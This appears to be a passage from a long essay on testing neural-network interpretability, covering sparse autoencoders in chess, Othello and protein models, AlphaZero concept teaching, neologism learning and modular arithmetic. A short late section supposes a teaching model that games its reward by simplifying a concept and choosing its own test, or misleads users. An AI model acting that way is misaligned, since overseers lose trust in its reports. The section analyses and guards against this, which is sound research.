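| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is strong evidence that SAEs can find real structure that a network learned, since no one had to recognise anything and random weights gave very poor results. The linear probes show that SAEs also miss some of this structure, but the probes, unlike the SAEs, were trained with the right answers.

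Coverage tests whether an SAE has a feature for each of a set of properties that people already know, so an SAE could score 1 and still have thousands of other features that nobody understands. Karvonen and colleagues report that many features reflected surface details, such as particular tokens in the list of moves. They also scored strategic properties, such as a pinned piece, which they chose from their own knowledge of chess and earlier research. These properties would not include a strategic concept that no player has. Other researchers have tried to teach such concepts to grandmasters.

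### "Black and white" or "mine and yours"

The choice of properties can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the Othello model, used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly but probes with an extra layer did well, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

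In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of predicting its colour.

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest state of the square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
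| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained nearly the same result, with linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reaching 99.5%.

The two sets of labels contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

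c = m × t

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the two colours in all four cases. Black discs have (m, t) equal to (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and any weighted sum that is positive for both of these, even with a constant added, is also positive for at least one of the two white cases. So a model that represents m along one direction will seem complicated to anyone who tests for c with a linear probe.

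The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the appropriate direction to the activations, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the change and 0.10 with it.

People describe Othello discs by colour because that is what they see. In 2022, researchers had a perfect record of every board, but they labelled the discs by colour, which made a simple structure look complicated. An answer key therefore doesn't remove the human prior, because people still choose how to write it. Karvonen and colleagues found the same problem with SAEs in chess, where interpretable features typically tracked things like "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". They avoided it by using only positions with white to move.

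People can grasp "mine" and "yours" as easily as "black" and "white", so this isn't an example of a concept that people can't understand. Finding the right terms also didn't explain the whole model. Towards the end of a game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares are empty.

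### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to predict hidden ones from the rest of the chain. Almost nobody can read such a sequence the way they read a sentence. The known answers about proteins are less complete than those about a chessboard, but there are many of them.

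In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2, which has 8 million weights. They turned the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers into 10,240 features. They compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed proteins. The concepts include binding sites, where a protein attaches to another molecule, and domains, which are stretches that often fold and function as a unit. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

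| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | up to 143 | 15 | 0 |

The gap between 2,548 and 46 is partly due to the SAE having 32 times as many units. In the best layer, about 25% of SAE features and 14% of neurons have matches. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence for SAEs, although more units also give more chances of a match. Simon and Zou say elsewhere that Swiss-Prot labels less than 20% of features across layers. The 2,548 may count some features more than once, because their method counts matching pairs of features and concepts.

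The matches are unlikely to be luck. Comparing every feature with every concept at five activity thresholds takes about 22 million comparisons, so some would match by chance. But a match had to hold on new proteins, and the model with shuffled weights had no matches, although it did have hundreds of features for single kinds of amino acid.

A match can still give a feature too broad a name. One feature was active at just two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long. It had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.011, for an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, giving a feature full credit if it is active anywhere in the domain, which raised this feature's score to 1. This is a sensible way to credit a precise feature, but "detects this domain" is too broad a description of a feature that detects two positions, just as "face detector" would be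 too broad for one that detects two dark spots.

### Looking for what a feature predicts

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, started from measured properties of whole proteins, whereas matching starts from a list of concepts. They trained SAEs on a larger version of ESM-2, with 650 million weights, and used the features to predict properties such as where in a cell a protein ends up. They then examined the features that contributed most to each prediction.

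For proteins that go to the cell nucleus, the most important features included ones for known nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that direct a protein there. Adams and colleagues point out that this result would have been a strong hypothesis if biologists had not already known about these signals. For heat stability, the predictions relied mostly on how much of each amino acid a protein contained. This explanation is less exciting, and an expert looking for sophisticated biology might have missed it.

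Someone still had to interpret the important features. Adams and colleagues chose layers to discuss partly because the layers' features seemed interpretable or notable, so the examples don't show how often the method works. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that finding the physical meaning of features still depends heavily on experts' manual analysis.

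Some newer work compares features with experiments as well as with labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined features matched to biological concepts and mutations that replace one amino acid. Mutations that silenced a feature at more positions also reduced the protein's function more in laboratory measurements. The researchers hadn't used those measurements to find the features, so this is good evidence that the features track something biologically important.

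Researchers have found similar matches in DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its features correspond to known elements such as the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they process its message, and introns, the parts they cut out. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes the work behind these findings. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, SAE features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations based on genomic concepts.

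### When a feature matches nothing

If Swiss-Prot labels fewer than a fifth of the features, the rest could be noise, known biology that the database lacks, or something new. The F1 threshold also excludes features that biologists could easily name. Suppose a feature is active only on one branch of a protein family, with perfect precision, and that this branch makes up a share s of the family. Then

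F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

which is above 0.5 only if s is more than one third. A perfect detector of a branch that makes up a quarter of the family would score 0.4 and count as unmatched.

The same formula applies to gaps in the database. If a feature perfectly detects a real element but the database labels only a share s of the element's occurrences, the feature's measured precision is s and its recall is 1. It will fail to match if s is less than a third. Gaps this large are plausible for short functional patterns called motifs. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 motifs as of 2025, because identifying one by experiment is slow.

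Some apparent errors do turn out to be missing labels in the database. Simon and Zou found a feature that was active on a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Swiss-Prot labeled the motif in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. A second database, InterPro, listed the motif in that protein too, which indicates that the feature was correct and Swiss-Prot was missing the label.

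However, that was a missing label rather than new biology. Reviewers of *InterPLM* asked whether BLAST, a standard tool that searches for similar sequences, would also have found it. A feature is much less valuable for discovery if a simple search gives the same answer.

Other features are harder to explain. Adams and colleagues found one that helped to predict which proteins end up in membranes and was active mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine. They don't know why, but suggest that it could reflect biased training data, a flaw in the SAE or the protein model, or an undiscovered mechanism. The feature's usefulness for prediction doesn't show which explanation is right, because biased data can also support good predictions on similar data.

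*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines unannotated features in two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 41% and 55% of the features had no annotation. Of these, 95–98.5% tended to be active together with annotated features. This is only weak evidence that they represent related biology, because the researchers had sorted the features into just 6–12 groups that contained 96–99.5% of all features, so almost any feature would share a group with annotated ones. The researchers conclude that most unannotated features are probably not random noise, but that this doesn't make them biologically meaningful. Laboratory tests could provide stronger evidence.

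Having a language model describe every feature can hide the problem. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, including some with no match in Swiss-Prot. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature, with a median correlation of 0.72. This shows that unmatched features can be predictable. But Claude also received database information about each protein, so it could rely on what biologists had already written about similar proteins. The study also included only features that activated strongly on at least 20 proteins, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

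*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 features from a protein model with 6 billion weights. A team of GPT-5 agents wrote a detailed biological description of every feature. The larger model may well have more interpretable features than the small one. But judges who describe every feature have a naming rate of 100% whether or not the features have any structure, so only tests of the descriptions could show how many are right.

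### Why results from different domains are hard to compare

Models with random weights gave poor features in chess, Othello and proteins, but in language, Heap and colleagues often found similar scores for trained and random models. Because the domains differ in several other ways, this contrast doesn't establish that results are inflated in language but not elsewhere.

One confound is the sparsity of the data. Text suits SAEs because many of its concepts are rare, but Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more features were active at once in an Othello model than in language models. In some late layers, the average was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the model. SAEs may therefore do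 worse on board games for a reason unrelated to human familiarity.

The shuffled protein model may also have failed partly because it was small. It had only 8 million weights, fewer than any of the random language models, and the smallest of those scored relatively badly too. Trained protein models also give better results when they are larger. The revised version of *InterPLM* reports that the model with 650 million weights captures substantially more concepts than the one with 8 million, and *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a further improvement with 3 billion.

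The quality of the answer key also varies by domain. A chess program gives the exact position of every piece, but a protein database has gaps, so a method could find equally good features in both domains and still score lower on proteins.

I think the most important difference is in the scoring. The random language models had many features for single words, and the shuffled protein model had hundreds for single amino acids. An automated judge would give credit for an accurate description such as "active on glycine", but the comparison with Swiss-Prot concepts gave the shuffled model no credit for such features. Random networks may therefore behave in much the same way in both domains, even though the tests score them differently.

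### An experiment that would settle the matter

A fair test would keep the network, the features and the scoring the same, and change only how familiar the evidence is to the judge. This is possible with text, because a language model receives tokens as arbitrary numbers. In the passages that judges read, experimenters could consistently replace each word with its own invented word. The network's activity would not change, but the judges could no longer rely on knowing English.

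Unit 212, for example, responds to the word "port" in any sense. If the experimenters print "port" as "velk", a judge will see "velk" in all twenty sentences and probably describe the unit correctly, while a judge who reads English will think of harbours. For a feature that does represent harbours, the English reader would do better, because they would connect "port", "dock" and "marina", while the other judge would see three unrelated words and might give up.

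Both groups would then use their descriptions to predict activity on new passages, including difficult ones about USB ports and marinas. Suppose these were the results (the numbers are invented).

| What the judges read | Features named | Named correctly | Named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Invented words | 45% | 35% | 10% |

Knowing English would then have raised the naming rate by 35 percentage points, 15 from correct descriptions and 20 from inflation. If the share of wrong names were the same in both groups, familiarity would add only knowledge. The experimenters should include random directions among the features as a control. They should also limit how much text each judge sees, because a language model might otherwise work out what the invented words mean.

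Invented words are an extreme case, since most judges of protein features know some biology. A less extreme experiment would teach chess to a random half of a group of non-players, have everyone describe the same SAE features, and check the descriptions against the true positions. Random assignment matters because people who already play chess may differ from others in many ways besides knowing the game. In a similar experiment with proteins, researchers could hide some known concepts from the judges and count how many they rediscover, to estimate roughly how often judges miss real structure.

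None of the experiments above on saliency maps, board games or proteins isolates familiarity in this way. Colin and colleagues came closest by using the same kinds of map on all three tasks, but they also changed the images and what the classifiers relied on. Karvonen and colleagues had an excellent answer key but no human judges, and Simon and Zou didn't compare judges who knew biology with judges who didn't.

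## Can people learn a concept that only the model has?

An experimenter can hide a concept from a judge only if somebody already knows it, but a capable model may rely on concepts that nobody has. A judge who can't name one of the model's units therefore doesn't know whether the unit lacks structure or the judge lacks the concept. Teaching can help to settle this. If people who couldn't name a unit learn from examples to predict its activity, the unit has learnable structure.

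### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the concepts a machine uses from those its human interpreter understands. Some of the concepts that only the machine has are just unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort and a good explanation. Others may be "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation but have no workable translation into human terms.

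Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability must produce explanations people can understand, and that no such explanation can cover a computation that depends on alien concepts. If a model relies heavily on these concepts, better tools won't help. Anyone who expects the field to succeed therefore assumes that models have few important alien concepts. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of this class to later work, and offer the principle as a conjecture without arguing that it is true.

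Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps a person with enough time, notes and good explanations could similarly understand any intelligence of the same class. But a person could simulate a network by working through all its arithmetic on paper and still have no idea what it was doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that researchers know every weight in a network without understanding it. The principle requires an account short enough for a person to grasp, and the comparison with computers doesn't show that one exists.

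Experiments can't easily refute the strong principle, because its defenders can always blame a failure on poor teaching or too little time. A success is more informative, since it shows that at least one unfamiliar concept wasn't alien.

### Towards human concepts or away from them

An older conjecture, attributed to Chris Olah, who led the early work on feature visualisation, is that interpretability rises and then falls as models become more capable. Weak models would have muddled concepts that are hard to read. As models approached human ability, their concepts would become clearer and more like ours, which would make them easier to interpret. Beyond human ability, models would develop concepts that people don't share, and interpretability would fall again. The conjecture doesn't rest on measurements of this trend.

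The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts no such fall. Ronge and colleagues describe it as the claim that cognitive systems in general converge on concepts similar to human ones. One reason to expect this is that people and models face the same world, and some ways of dividing it up are useful for almost any purpose.

Chess provides evidence for both views. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. That is good evidence of convergence, because nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded humanlike play. But the probes tested only for concepts that people had listed, so they couldn't detect any others.

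Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". However, the deeper layers may simply be choosing a move, which doesn't require a full description of the position. They could also encode the same concepts in other terms, as the Othello model did with "mine" and "yours". The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that new concepts have replaced the human ones.

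Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue against what they call "automatic convergence". They accept that the gap between people and machines may have narrowed while machines were catching up, but expect it to widen with superhuman machines, which by definition can do things we don't yet know how to do. This argument conflates ability with concepts. A chess program can beat everyone by examining more positions, using only concepts that its opponents also have.

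Results from image networks don't settle the question either. Foundation models scored lower with human raters than a supervised network did, but raters may do badly simply because features are spread across an image. A model could also share most human concepts and have a few important ones of its own, so the two views are more compatible than they seem.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to find concepts that only the model has and teach them to people. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

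AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts that it had learned late in training. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero that differed slightly in strength (75 points on the Elo rating scale) chose different moves.

For each position, the search supplies a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The researchers looked for a direction v that solves

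minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

leaving aside the useless solution in which v is zero. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the inferior one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of the entries at zero.

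One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 dimensions. In a space that large, some direction will nearly always satisfy a few dozen constraints, whether or not it represents anything general, so they had to filter the candidate directions.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

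Students that practised a concept improved more than students that practised on random positions, both on new examples of the concept and on random positions. The positions selected for the concept were therefore better training material in general, and the students' gains didn't come only from learning that concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed v better than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, no matter how many were used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving under 2% of the original candidates.

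"Novel" here means poorly represented in games that people have played, so a grandmaster may already understand a "novel" plan that seldom arises in them. As broader evidence of new concepts, the researchers report that activity in one layer spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. This 5% difference shows that AlphaZero's games produce some patterns of activity that human games don't, but it doesn't show that each extra dimension is a concept.

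### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random, and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated.

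| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(The published table gives the last grandmaster's gain as 6 points, apparently counting one extra puzzle out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the last four.

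Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what these two puzzles have in common. Their best description, that the concept uses tactical threats to achieve strategic and preventive goals, would fit many plans in chess. So a player may have begun to learn a concept that nobody could describe well. The grandmasters' praise of the ideas as "clever" and "very nice" is evidence only that the ideas are plausible.

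Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, the chance of improvement on at least 8 of the 10 concepts that changed would be about 5.5%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if the 13 concepts are treated as separate measurements, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. That is still fairly good evidence that the grandmasters improved.

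It is less certain what the grandmasters learned. The puzzles came from positions in which even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the obvious move was probably often wrong. A grandmaster who noticed this could have scored better just by looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it is less likely with such experienced players than with weaker ones, because they already look for hidden ideas routinely. That is reasonable, though the player whose score rose from 0 to 5 evidently had something to learn about the kind of answer required. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on random positions, as there was for the student networks.

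The study also can't show how often the model has concepts that people lack, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that passed the first filter. That filter discarded anything the student network failed to learn, which would include noise and quirks of single positions, but perhaps also real concepts that are hard to teach.

### Learning, recognition and practice

The same test could apply to any unit. A learner sees inputs that activate the unit and inputs that don't, then predicts its activity on new ones. To separate learning from recognition, the experimenter needs to measure accuracy near the start as well as at the end. To separate learning the concept from getting used to the task, some learners need equal practice without the concept:

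concept learning = gain after practising the concept − gain after equal practice on other concepts

Suppose that guessing is right half the time and that an experiment gives these invented results.

| Unit | After two examples | After 50 more examples of this unit | After 50 examples of other units instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to faces | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Has an unfamiliar but learnable pattern | 52% | 80% | 56% |
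| Has no consistent pattern | 50% | 51% | 51% |

People recognise the first unit almost at once, so their high final score is weak evidence of learning. A judge asked to name the other two units would probably give up on both, but people can learn the second. Their scores on it improved by 28 points, of which 4 came from practice on other units and 24 from learning the concept itself.

An alien concept would give the same results as the unit with no pattern. A network learner could help tell them apart, because if it succeeds where people fail, the pattern exists but people haven't been able to learn it. Schut and colleagues used their student network to choose which concepts to show people. Giving people a sample of the rejected concepts too would show how often people and the network disagree. The student should preferably be a different kind of network, since an earlier version of AlphaZero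 may find AlphaZero's concepts unusually easy to learn.

In the chess study, the control group should practise on AlphaZero puzzles that are just as hard and surprising but illustrate other concepts. If half of the grandmasters' 22-point gain came from general practice, an experimenter would need roughly 300 answers on the final test from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the other half. That is about six times as many as the study collected. Four world champions could hardly answer that many puzzles, but strong club players might, if they are able to learn the concepts.

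A teaching test doesn't depend on anyone finding a description convincing, but a learner can still pass it with the wrong concept. Someone who studied unit 212 using only shipping news would learn to look for harbours, so the final test has to include other cases, such as a USB port.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without needing a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people and machines will need new words to discuss such concepts. A familiar name encourages people to assume that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Calling a unit "sentiment_M" instead of "sentiment" reminds researchers that the machine's version may differ in ways they haven't discovered. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in ordinary language might also work, but a word is shorter and people can combine it with others. They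 also accept that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it.

The method adds one new token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. The training examples pair requests containing the new word with answers that show the concept and answers that don't. The model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word.

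In one experiment, the word stood for answers that the model itself rates highly. The researchers had the open model Gemma write several answers to each question and rate them, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. Asking for an "extremely not" good answer could produce a refusal, which was often what Gemma rated lowest. A reader could learn something about Gemma's preferences from this, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone did.

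In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, then had Gemma explain each one. They tested each explanation by putting it in the request in place of the word. The table shows how far the word and its explanation each moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) towards the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

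| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations often worked, even though nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But an explanation can work without being accurate. The one for wrong answers called for a single random word or a string of random characters, whereas the training examples were incorrect answers to the questions. It scored 127% because the judge model rated the resulting answers as even more wrong.

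An explanation that works on a model may mean nothing to a person. In an earlier informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned to associate with single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". Two models that respond to "lack" in the same way would pass a test of communication that most people would fail.

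The seven concepts were all human ones, which made the results easy to check. The researchers also trained a word for a concept with no ordinary name, answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. The learner was again a model. An experimenter could test whether people can learn the concept by having them predict, before and after practice, which of two answers Gemini assigns a higher probability.

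### Models as teachers

Examples alone may be an inefficient way to teach. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why their plans fail. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself teach. Over a long conversation, it would keep track of what the learner knows and choose explanations to match. The paper describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that gives a concept a new name, such as "super_chess_37", and designs puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone.

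This example is hypothetical, and such a teacher would be hard to evaluate because every learner would have a different conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest replacing some of the learners with language models. "Lack" is a reason to be cautious, since a lesson that works on a model might not work on a person.

The more serious worry is that the model might teach something simpler than the concept it uses. If developers reward a teaching model for fast progress and let it set the final test, the quickest way to teach unit 212 is to give the label "harbours" and then ask only about harbours. The learner would get full marks, even if the model intended no deception. The AlphaZero study reduced this risk by using the program's own lines of play as lessons and splitting the puzzles at random. With a conversational teacher, someone other than the model should choose the test cases and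 take the correct answers from the model's recorded activity, not from its descriptions of itself.

A simplified concept can be useful if its limits are known. The rule that a queen is worth nine points helps beginners, although AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depends on an exception to it. Testing the simplified concept on varied cases can measure how often it fails.

Deliberate deception is harder to handle. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that misleads its users, and that methods which examine the internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, since its answers would have to stay consistent with the effects of changes it didn't choose. This might expose some lies, but a model could also give a wrong explanation without intending to deceive.

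Random test cases could also miss a rare exception that the teacher left out, just as five random passages would usually miss the error in the description "years 2000 and 2001". The learner could then score perfectly without learning the part of the concept that matters most for safety.

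## Which checks need nobody to recognise the feature?

Teaching tests rely on learning instead of recognition, but a learner can still pick up the wrong concept. Researchers can also check an account of a network against arithmetic, the effect of changing the network, an answer they planted themselves, or the outside world. These checks use measurements instead of someone's judgement that a pattern looks right, but people still choose what to measure, and their expectations can influence that choice.

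### An algorithm that nobody would guess from examples

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number was a separate token, with no indication of its size. The network quickly memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible sums it was trained on, but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

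Top-activating examples would have done little to reveal how the network did this. One neuron's activity rises and falls 42 times as an input goes from 0 to 112, so its strongest examples would look like an arbitrary list of sums.

The network turned out to work like a clock. It converts each number into an angle and adds the angles, which wrap around by themselves. For an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, it starts from the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them:

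cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by computing

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder.

A 12-hour clock, with 30° per hour, is a smaller example. The hours 9 and 5 are at the angles 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for their sum, which is the angle 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87 and the answer 8 scores −1.

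The scores for 2 and 3 differ only slightly, and modulo 113 the gap between the right answer and the next-highest-scoring one would be only 0.0015. Using more frequencies widens the gap. If the clock also uses 150° per hour and adds the two scores, the answer 2 gets 2 points, the next-highest-scoring answers get 1 and the answer 3 gets 0. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

They tested this account by altering the network and measuring its loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer more probability.

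| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises from almost zero to 5.27 (4.73 would be pure guessing) |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | Falls by 70% |

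These tests are much stricter than asking whether a description fits some examples, because the formulas give a number for each neuron on each sum. They also check whether the account leaves out anything important. If the network had relied on something besides the five frequencies, removing everything else would have made it perform worse.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to detect progress that the network's accuracy did not show. They tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the network could do new sums.

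An exact analysis can still miss structure if it uses the wrong mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had looked for frequencies in the same way as for addition and found nearly all of them present, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. But multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if you write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies and showed that the algorithm was again a clock. As with "black" and "white" discs in Othello, the terms that seemed natural to people had made a simple mechanism look complicated.

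How far such an account applies to other networks is also uncertain. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that did modular addition with pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. Nanda and colleagues could also list every input to their network, all 12,769 sums, which nobody can do for a language model.

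### Writing the prediction down first

Nobody has a formula for most units, so researchers remove or amplify a unit and see how the model's behaviour changes. This tests a description best if they first write down a prediction that a rival description contradicts. If unit 212 represents "harbours and shipping", deleting it should make the model worse at continuing sentences about marinas but not sentences about USB ports, whereas the reverse should happen if it represents the word "port". To decide between the two descriptions, the researcher only has to compare the error rates on the two kinds of sentence.

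Without a written prediction, the result again depends on the judge's eye for patterns. Ronge and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". In another Anthropic study, researchers verified their feature descriptions by checking whether amplification changed the output "in intuitive ways". A judge who knows the description will readily see it in the output. In Ronge and colleagues' own experiments, the effects depended heavily on the layer, amplification strength and context. Anyone who picks these settings after seeing the results has many chances to get the expected answer.

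### Do higher scores go with better steering?

If interpretability scores measure understanding, features with high scores should be good for steering. As mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.30). Their 90 SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A judge model gave each steered answer between 0 and 2 points for expressing the intended concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

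3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that ignores the concept scores zero, however fluent it is.

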